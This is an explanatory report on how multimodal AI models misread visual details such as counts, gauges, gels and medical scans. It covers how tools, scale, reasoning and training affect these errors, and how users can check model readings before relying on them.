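All four narrow the gap, but by very different amounts. Image tools have produced some of the largest gains. On VIALS, a test of laboratory images, they raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy from 24.4% to 65.8%. Longer reasoning helps much less when a model has misread the picture. Newer models and targeted training have greatly reduced some weaknesses, such as trouble finding small buttons on a screen, but counting has improved more slowly.

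### Larger and newer models

Comparing models from one family is the best way to see the effect of size alone, because a newer model usually also differs from its predecessor in training data and methods. *Genesis* (2026), a paper on training, lists scores for two versions of Qwen3-VL, with four and eight billion parameters. The larger one did better on picture-based questions in mathematics (78.2% against 74.3%) and logic (55.9% against 50.3%). But on BabyVision, the test based on children's visual puzzles, it scored 10.8%, while the smaller one scored 15.0%. The difference is only about 16 questions, so the larger model may not really be worse, but there is no sign that doubling the size helped.

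*Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested shape counting over a wider range of sizes, using six Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 235 billion parameters. Accuracy generally rose with size. But printing a number next to each shape raised every model's accuracy by a further 9.0 to 23.5 percentage points, and this gain did not steadily shrink as the models grew.

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, some weak points shrank much more than others:

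| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol's error | GPT-6 Astra's error | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing sheet music | 81% | 16% | 80% |
| Tracing lines | 72% | 16% | 78% |
| Finding elements on a screen | 23% | 7% | 68% |
| Judging relative orientation and viewpoint | 77% | 44% | 43% |
| Reading text content | 83% | 55% | 34% |
| Counting | 89% | 73% | 19% |

The sheet music and screen results come from OpenAI. The music error roughly measures how much of the transcription someone would have to correct. The other four results come from HumanSightBench, where a task counts as an error only after three wrong tries, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's.

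An overall score can hide uneven gains. GPT-6 Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at reading music and slightly better at counting, but it scored only 61.2 to Sol's 60.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The current version of the index is mainly text-based, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and the version that OpenAI used probably was too.

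### Longer reasoning

Suppose there are eleven forks on the birthday table, but two lie crossed and a model counts them as one and writes "ten forks". If it then works only from what it has written, it cannot correct the count, however long it reasons, because it would have written the same words about a table with ten forks.

Information theory calls this the data processing inequality. If X is the true number of forks, Y is the model's written description and Z is a conclusion drawn only from Y, then

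I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Reasoning can correct a misreading if the description contains a second clue, as when the minute hand of a clock shows that the hour must be wrong. It can't add a clue that the description left out.

Real models can use the visual tokens as well as their own words while they reason. If those tokens still distinguish the two forks, the mistake is a utilisation failure, and returning to the tokens can help. If the encoder has merged the forks, the model needs a new encoding, for example of an enlarged crop.

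*Genesis* argues that models seldom return to the image while reasoning. Their reasoning drifts towards what is likely based on text, and the drift builds up as the reasoning gets longer. The paper attributes this mainly to training data that does not tie each step of reasoning to something visible.

The measured gains are mostly small. On the *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* run by Roboflow, which sells computer vision software, Gemini 4 Neon averaged 92.9% at low reasoning effort and 94.0% at high effort, or about 15% fewer errors. *Humanity's First Exam* also found that reasoning helped visual perception far less than it helped text tasks.

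The form of the reasoning may matter more than its length. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which three ways of reasoning in words lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score on spatial questions about videos. The model judged relative distances more accurately when it laid out a map of the scene, which requires a position for every object rather than a phrase like "near the sofa".

### Cropping, zooming and measuring

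Image tools let a model write a short program, such as one that crops a picture, and get back a new image or numbers. The vision encoder then processes any new image from the beginning.

Cropping can recover detail lost in resizing, because a small crop from the original photograph can reach the encoder at full resolution. Enlarging a small picture only spreads its existing detail over more patches, but this may make the detail easier for the encoder to represent.

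Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026), in *VIALS*, measured how much this helps. Their benchmark has 161 questions about images that biologists use at work, such as gels, cell counts and maps of DNA. Without tools, the best models got only 26.5% right, and 83% to 93% of each model's errors came from reading the image incorrectly. Errors of visual quantity, such as miscounting cells, were the most common type for every model. The researchers then let seven models write code:

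| Model | Without tools | With tools | Increase in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139× |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28× |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432× |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5% | 45.8% | 37× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 40.4% | 11× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5% | 35.2% | 285× |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10× |

Lau and colleagues conclude that the models already had much of the scientific knowledge they needed but could not apply it after looking at the image only once. This seems right, since cropping an image of a gel doesn't teach a model any biology. But the tools also gave the models more time to reason and a way to calculate, so looking again may explain only part of the gain. The surrounding software mattered too. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 49.1% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it used 40 times as many tokens as without tools.

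### VIALS-AA

On November 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis published results for newer models on VIALS-AA, its own version of the test. Each model received the questions and the original image files on an isolated computer, where it could run Python code for up to 100 turns. It attempted all 161 tasks three times, and a task counted as solved only if all three answers were correct.

Gemini 4 Carbon solved the most tasks, 103 (64%). GPT-6 Astra solved two fewer, too small a difference to mean much.

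GPT-6 Astra was modestly more accurate than Claude Opus 5, which averaged 65.8% on single tries in August. GPT-6 Astra was right on all three tries for 63% of tasks and on one or two tries for about another 12%, so its average accuracy must have been about 67% to 71%. The comparison is approximate because the software and the marking differed. GPT-6 Astra still failed about a quarter of the tasks on every try.

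More inspection did not reliably produce better answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% but cost about 30 times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost $0.06. Artificial Analysis also found that more intelligent models tended to call fewer tools. This may be because a model that reads an image well the first time has less need to check it.

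One task shows why extra checking can fail. The models had to find protein spot 22 on a gel and estimate its molecular weight from a scale at the side. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and gave the right range, 40 to 50 kilodaltons (kDa). Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns and measured the spot's position against reference bands of known weight. If two bands with weights M₁ and M₂ are at heights y₁ and y₂, a spot at height y has a weight M given by

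log M = log M₁ + (log M₂ − log M₁) × (y − y₁)/(y₂ − y₁).

This gave 48.7 kDa, also in the right range. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns, viewed images 20 times, and used grids and guide lines, yet it answered 50 to 70 kDa. This was apparently because it measured from the printed label "22" and its arrow instead of the faint spot. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated that the label was level with about 53 kDa, only 13 pixels above the spot.

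The spot was also only about four pixels from the 50 kDa level, less than a third of the width of a typical 14-pixel patch. GPT-6 Astra's fourfold enlargement increased the distance to about 16 pixels, slightly more than one such patch. This may explain why one enlargement was enough, but OpenAI does not publish GPT-6 Astra's patch size.

Earlier models also made perceptual errors when they had tools. In a test of 2025 models, Scale AI attributed 70% to 82% of failures to visual perception. It also reports that human reference solutions typically needed fewer than five tool calls, while the models could make up to 20.

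### Models without native vision

VIALS-AA also includes models that cannot take images as input. They receive the same files and can run the same code, but have no tool for viewing pictures. Such a model can use text recognition software to read printed labels, or find the dark bands on a gel by calculating the average brightness of each row of pixels. The measurement may be very precise, but the model first has to work out from numbers alone which dark area is a protein and which is a smudge.

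Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, gave GPT-6 Astra the colour values of a small picture as a plain list of about 45,000 numbers, without the picture's width or height. The model correctly guessed that the picture was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. GPT-6 Astra has native vision, and the picture came from Wikipedia, so the model may already have learned what that card looks like. The experiment doesn't show that a text-only model could do the same, or that the method would work for a faint spot on a gel.

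### Marking counted objects

Chen and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University, Alibaba and the University of Macau tested whether numbers printed on a picture could help a model keep track of what it has counted, as moving each coin aside helps a person counting a pile.

Researchers generated 200 scenes, each with 5 to 47 outlined shapes, and asked five models how many shapes belonged to one class, such as parallelograms. Each scene had a plain version and a version with a number above every shape. The question stayed the same, and the numbers did not reveal which shapes to count. Numbering the shapes raised the accuracy of all five models, by 6.0 to 17.5 points.

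The written answers suggest why printed numbers helped. On one plain picture, GPT-5.4 mini described shapes with phrases such as "on the left side" and counted the same ellipse twice. With numbers printed on the picture, it listed the ellipses by label and got the total right. Only 15.5% of its answers on plain pictures used numbers or worked through rows and columns, while 86% of its answers on numbered pictures referred to the printed numbers.

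Numbering improved counting by 11.3 points on average, but shading the shapes improved it by only 1.7 points, and adding grid lines made it 4.1 points worse. The benefit therefore came from the numbers, not from making the picture more detailed. Shading did help the models compare the sizes of shapes, and a grid helped them follow a shape as it was moved or rotated.

Chen and colleagues call the underlying problem a reference gap, meaning that a model detects the objects but fails to keep track of which one it is referring to. As evidence, they report that Claude Opus 4.7 counted the total number of shapes correctly in 96.5% of scenes and classified 95.9% of single shapes correctly, but counted the requested class correctly in only 72.0% of scenes. They infer that most counting errors do not come from missing or misreading individual shapes.

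That inference is weaker than it looks, because small error rates add up across a scene. An average scene had about three shapes of the requested class and 16 others. If Claude Opus 4.7 missed 4.1% of the requested shapes and wrongly included 1% of the others, with independent errors, it would get only about 75% of scenes right. Numbering also improved its score by only about six points, leaving most of its errors. Losing track better explains the errors of GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-VL, which gained about 17 points each from numbering.

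Numbering is also harder to apply to a photograph. A program drew these scenes, so it had the position of every shape. To number the forks on the birthday table, a model first has to find them, and any fork it misses will get no number.

In a further experiment, an agent running GPT-5.5 drew its own marks on street maps. It received example pictures, a drawing script and written rules for choosing a type of mark. It marked 57 of 100 maps, and its overall score rose from about 76% to 80%. A gain that small on 100 questions could easily be chance, so this is much weaker evidence than the results with ready-made numbers.

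### Training on perceptual tasks

Tools leave the model itself unchanged, while training aims to make it read the picture better in the first place. *Genesis* describes one way to create training pictures for this:

1. An AI model identifies what the answer to a question depends on, such as the number of forks in a photograph.
2. An image generator makes an edit that changes the answer, for example by removing a fork.
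3. The generator varies details that don't affect the answer, such as the lighting or background.
4. The system writes out reasoning for each picture, from the overall scene to the relevant objects and then to the answer.

The same question now has different answers for different pictures, so a model that ignores the picture will often be wrong. This addresses a weakness of ordinary training, which can do little to penalize a model for answering from what it expects to see.

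The model then learns by reinforcement. It writes several answers to a question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The score is

R = α₁R(answer) + α₂R(reasoning) + α₃R(format),

where the weights add up to one and α₁ is the largest. Another AI model scores the reasoning for logic, completeness and consistency. Rewarding only the final answer would treat a lucky guess the same as a correct count.

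To test the result on unfamiliar material, the researchers created UNREAL, a set of 600 questions whose answers depend on a rule shown in the picture, even when that rule contradicts the textbook. They report that a four-billion-parameter model with the training beat eight-billion-parameter models without it on several tasks. This is encouraging, but the same process generated the training and test pictures, so the test material may be more familiar to the model than it sounds. Beating a larger model is also not always difficult, since the eight-billion model without this training was already behind the four-billion one on BabyVision.

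DeepSeek's *Thinking with Visual Primitives* (2026) builds marking into training. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the model learns to include points and boxes in its reasoning, so a phrase like "this fork" comes with a location. They caution that DeepSeek compared a newly trained model with other models, so differences in data or design may explain part of its advantage.

Training can be very effective on a narrow task, as it was in the experiment with coloured blocks, but it is much less clear how far such gains carry over. GPT-4.1 read normal clocks well but often mixed up the hands when they were thin, so a model that does well on one version of a task can fail on another that looks only slightly different.

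### Finding things on a screen

ScreenSpot-Pro tests one step in operating a computer, choosing where to click. Its screenshots come from professional software, in which the right button may be tiny. GPT-6 Astra found 92.7% of the targets without tools, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.3% for Claude Fable 5. Because GPT-6 Astra had no tools to crop the screenshots, its gain must come from the model or from how OpenAI's systems prepare the images.

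Scores on whole computer tasks improved less. On OSWorld 2.0, which gives partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7%, although GPT-6 Astra took only about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. At 76.9% accuracy per click, a 20-click task would succeed only 0.5% of the time if every click had to be right the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than that, even allowing for partial credit. Most buttons are probably easier to find than those in ScreenSpot-Pro, and a model can close a menu it opened by mistake.

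Such corrections are one reason native vision matters for computer use. In KrASIA's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 expose widening divide over native multimodality*, a researcher says that a model without native vision "has no eyes" and gets feedback only as text.

OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's overall progress to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not explain what made it better at finding buttons. Training data probably helped. Software records the exact position of every button it draws, so developers can produce any number of correctly labelled screenshots and check automatically whether a click worked. They may be able to do the same with sheet music, since a notation program stores every note it prints. There is also a large market for models that can use a computer.

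### Is the problem only a lack of training data?

If the gap exists only because models have had too little training on visual detail, more of that training should close it. The rapid gains on tasks involving screens, sheet music and clocks fit this explanation, as does the experiment with coloured blocks.

The other possibility is that each weakness needs its own fix. This would explain why GPT-6 Astra made 78% fewer errors than its predecessor in line tracing but only 19% fewer in counting. It also fits the finding that counting, comparing sizes and following a moving shape benefit from different marks.

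Counting is the hardest case to explain under the first view, because counting pictures are at least as easy to generate as screenshots. A short program can draw any number of shapes and record the correct total. Developers may not have made the effort, since fewer customers pay for counting than for computer use. Alternatively, more pictures may not be enough, because a model also needs a way to keep track of what it has counted. Companies publish too little about their training data to show which explanation is right.

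A direct test would be to train a model on one visual task and measure it on a related one left out of training, such as pressure gauges after clocks, or forks after blocks. Large gains on the second task would support the first view. Until then, the evidence slightly favours separate repairs. Developers can often fix a particular weakness once they work on it, but a model's progress at finding buttons is not a good reason to expect it to count forks.

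## What follows for using these models in practice?

A good summary of a picture is weak evidence that a model has read the details correctly, so users should separately check any count, dose or measurement that matters. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, found that 91.8% of GPT-4o's descriptions of blind people's photographs contained no invented details, but that 22.2% of its answers to their follow-up questions were at least partly wrong.

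Suppose a technician photographs 20 pressure gauges and asks a model to write an inspection report. If the model reads each gauge correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, about 36% of such reports (0.95²⁰) will have all 20 readings right. The other 64% will contain at least one wrong reading but be just as well written, because "6.2 bar" fits into a sentence as easily as "2.6 bar". For 95% of reports to be free of errors, the model would have to read each gauge correctly about 99.7% of the time.

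Models read real gauges much less accurately than that. *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 2,922 tasks based on industrial monitoring images. The best model gave both the right number and the right unit only 25.7% of the time, even though each model was scored on its best run out of five. Most models were much better at units than at numbers, so a wrong number often came with the right unit, which makes it look more credible. On gauges that show an oil level, models sometimes answered with words such as "STOP", apparently copied from nearby text.

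The paper gives no human score, though it describes gauge reading as easy for trained operators. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on videos of three kinds of moving gauge and concluded that the models were not reliable enough for safety-critical monitoring. Newer models may do better, but both results fit the earlier prediction that models would have the same trouble with gauges as with clocks.

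### Wrong answers that read well

A 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which 758 consultants worked with or without GPT-4, shows how good writing can mislead people. Across 18 tasks that suited the model, such as planning a new shoe, those who used it completed 12.2% more, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work.

Other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance.

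| Result on the brand task | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training in prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

The graders who scored coherence did not know the right answer. By the paper's estimates, wrong recommendations written with AI scored about 7, while correct ones written without it scored about 6. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would often have preferred a wrong one.

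GPT-4 is now very old, and the experiment had only one task of this kind, which involved no images. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people judge AI-assisted work than of what current models get wrong.

In a 2026 *Radiology* study of chest images, better explanations from a model similarly made readers less likely to reject its correct suggestions but more likely to accept its wrong ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Expertise protected readers somewhat, and more than confidence did.

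### Descriptions for blind users

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gave an app that ran on GPT-4o to 20 people who were blind or had low vision. Over two weeks in late 2024, the participants took photographs, received a one-sentence description of each, and could then ask questions.

In the description, which served as a summary, GPT-4o could leave out anything unclear, and the researchers counted invented details, but not omissions, as errors. The follow-up questions more often depended on an exact detail, such as a cooking time or a medicine dose.

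Participants asked 549 questions that the photographs could answer. GPT-4o gave no usable answer to 81 of them, often because it declined to respond, and made errors in 122 of the other 468 (26%). Of its 118 answers about text and graphics, 54 (46%) contained an error, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. A wrong dose can harm someone, and a user who cannot see the label is unlikely to notice the mistake.

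Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. They usually gave low ratings when they could check the answer at once. For example, the app reported no blue mould on one participant's piece of cheese, but a friend nearby could see some. High ratings may therefore partly reflect undiscovered mistakes. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which blind participants caught only half of an object recogniser's mistakes with common foods.

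Current models read text much better than GPT-4o did, so they probably make considerably fewer errors. The remaining errors may be harder to catch, because people have less reason to check a tool that is nearly always right.

### Medical images

A model can fluently describe a scan and list possible diagnoses, but the correct diagnosis may depend on one faint line or shadow. If the model misses it, the patient may go untreated or receive the wrong treatment.

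*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested models on 50 deliberately difficult cases. On MRI scans, radiologists were right 98% of the time, while GPT-5, the best of the five models, was right 45% of the time. On CT scans, GPT-5 was right 22% of the time. A few months later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% across all the cases, ahead of trainee radiologists (45%) but well behind qualified ones (83%), according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

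The second version of the test has 200 cases and also takes account of how confident a model is. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. If an answer is worth *c* points and has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

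*cp* − *c*(1 − *p*) = *c*(2*p* − 1).

A model should therefore answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the human experts. But on the score that includes confidence, the experts earned 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, earned 758. A hospital that looked only at accuracy could easily miss this gap. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often.

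### Household robots

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated robot with a camera in its head. Each model practises a task five times and then attempts it in ten new scenes.

Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and most could usually play a given melody on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra did best overall, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts.

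Understanding an instruction such as "load the dishwasher" is the part of a robot's job most like summarizing. Placing a plate in a narrow slot requires exact positions, and a mistake in a real kitchen could break the plate or hurt someone. The scores show that a robot that can cross a room to the dishwasher may not be able to load it. However, they don't separate vision errors from trouble with grasping, so poor vision may not be the main cause of the failures.

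### Testing the exact task

A high general score is a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that published the study. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general ability. The tasks were not specifically visual, but models' visual skills are uneven, so users have even more reason to run their own tests.

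The test should use the exact task and the user's own images, including bad ones. Shen and colleagues attributed 20.7% of wrong gauge readings to the camera's angle, 18.3% to partial obstruction and 37.1% to a mixture of problems. A test with clear, head-on photographs would miss most of these errors.

A small test can be enough to reject a model. A model that read gauges as badly as those in *InSituMeasure* would probably get most of the first 20 wrong. Showing that a model is reliable takes far more images. If it makes no mistakes on *n* images, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 100 correct readings, the error rate could be 3%, and at that rate only 54% of reports covering 20 gauges would be free of errors. Showing that the model reaches 99.7% accuracy would take about 1,200 correct readings in a row.

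Few users will run a test that large. For most of them, testing is mainly a way to find out what a model can't do.

### Repeating the question

Asking the same question several times can reveal unreliable details, even to someone who cannot see the picture. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) gave 15 blind participants either one description of a picture or nine, three from each of three models. The participants had up to four minutes to point out anything unreliable.

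| What participants received | Unreliable claims reported per picture | Reliability rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| A list of nine descriptions | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Nine descriptions combined, with disagreements marked | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one, so participants did not necessarily become five times better at spotting any given mistake. But only 13 of their 118 reports with the combined version were false alarms, so they weren't simply doubting everything.

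The technician could do something similar by having the model read each gauge twice, in separate conversations so that the first answer doesn't influence the second. A person would then check only the gauges where the two readings differ. If each reading is 95% accurate and errors are independent, that would be about two of the 20 gauges. Both readings would be wrong for only 0.25% of gauges, so at least 95% of reports would have no errors after the person's corrections, up from 36%.

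But if the model makes the same mistake every time, the readings never differ and the figure stays at 36%. Real models sometimes repeat their mistakes, as they did when asked where the cartoon fox was looking. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but when an error would be serious, the answer is worth checking even if the readings agree.

### Asking where the answer is

A user can also ask the model to mark or crop the part of the image that contains the answer. Checking a reading against one marked dial is much quicker than searching a photograph of a whole control room. The user would also see if the model had taken an oil level from a "STOP" sign.

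This rule has less direct evidence behind it than repeating the question does. The location a model gives can be wrong, like the coordinates that models gave for the coloured rings, and a model may point to the right dial and still misread it.

A model sometimes gives a correct answer but takes it from the wrong place in the image. Suppose two neighbouring gauges both show 6 bar, and the model reads the one on the left when the user asked about the one on the right. The answer is correct only while the two pressures match, so the user should count it as a failure in a test.

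Asking the model how confident it is seems less useful. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that when researchers varied parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning, its stated confidence in what it had seen hardly changed in 64% to 73% of cases. After training meant to improve its confidence ratings, that share was slightly higher, at 70% to 79%. The confidence a model states may therefore have little to do with how it reached its answer.

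### Leaving exact facts to software or people

Programs built for one kind of measurement can be much more accurate than general models, as ESCounts was at counting many repetitions of an exercise. A multimodal model can still write the report using the program's numbers.

Some evidence supports using specialised software in medicine too. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a radiology model, reports that no general-purpose model passed a single practice sheet for a British radiology exam. The developer has an interest in this result, and for one part of the exam it used a much stricter pass mark than the roughly 50% set by human experts.

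Models designed for medicine can also fail. Google's MedGemma models passed none of the sheets, and The Decoder reports that models trained for medical use were often confidently wrong on the second RadLE test. Shen and colleagues note that specialised gauge-reading programs work well in controlled conditions but handle only certain instruments and get worse with glare, blur and clutter. Specialised software therefore also needs to be tested on the user's own images.

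When no suitable program exists, a person can supply the exact facts and leave the rest to the model. In the *Radiology* study, the model's accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when experts described the images in words. This suggests the model could reason fairly well about the chest images once someone told it what they showed. Similarly, a blind person could let a model describe a medicine box but ask a pharmacist to confirm the dose.

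The person should read the detail before seeing the model's answer, because a persuasive explanation makes a wrong answer easier to accept. They also need to stay in practice. The Decoder cites a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

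### When an unreliable model is still worth using

People also make mistakes on these tasks. Without AI, 15.5% of the consultants gave the wrong recommendation. Qualified radiologists missed 17% of the difficult cases in the first RadLE test, and trainees missed 55%. An imperfect model can still be useful, and the fairest comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the job.

Whether a model that makes more errors than a person is worth using depends on the consequences of the extra errors. Suppose a technician takes a minute to read each gauge and misreads 1% of them, while a model takes none of the technician's time and misreads 5%. The model makes one extra error for every 25 gauges, so each extra error comes with 25 minutes of saved work. That is worth it if an error takes five minutes to correct in a logbook, but far from worth it if an error could leave a boiler above its safe pressure.

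Without these models, blind users often have to wait for help or go without the information. They may also not want to show someone else a medical letter or a payslip. In the diary study, one participant asked about the buttons above his plane seat. The answer was inaccurate, but it helped him begin to make sense of the layout, and he said such access could be "really life-changing". An inaccurate answer about a medicine would have been more serious.

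A model is also easier to use safely if its errors are predictable. Suppose it always misreads the same two of the technician's 20 gauges, and only those two. One comparison with a person's readings would reveal the problem, although repeating the question never would. The technician could then read those two gauges and leave the rest to the model, at least until someone moves the camera or updates the model.
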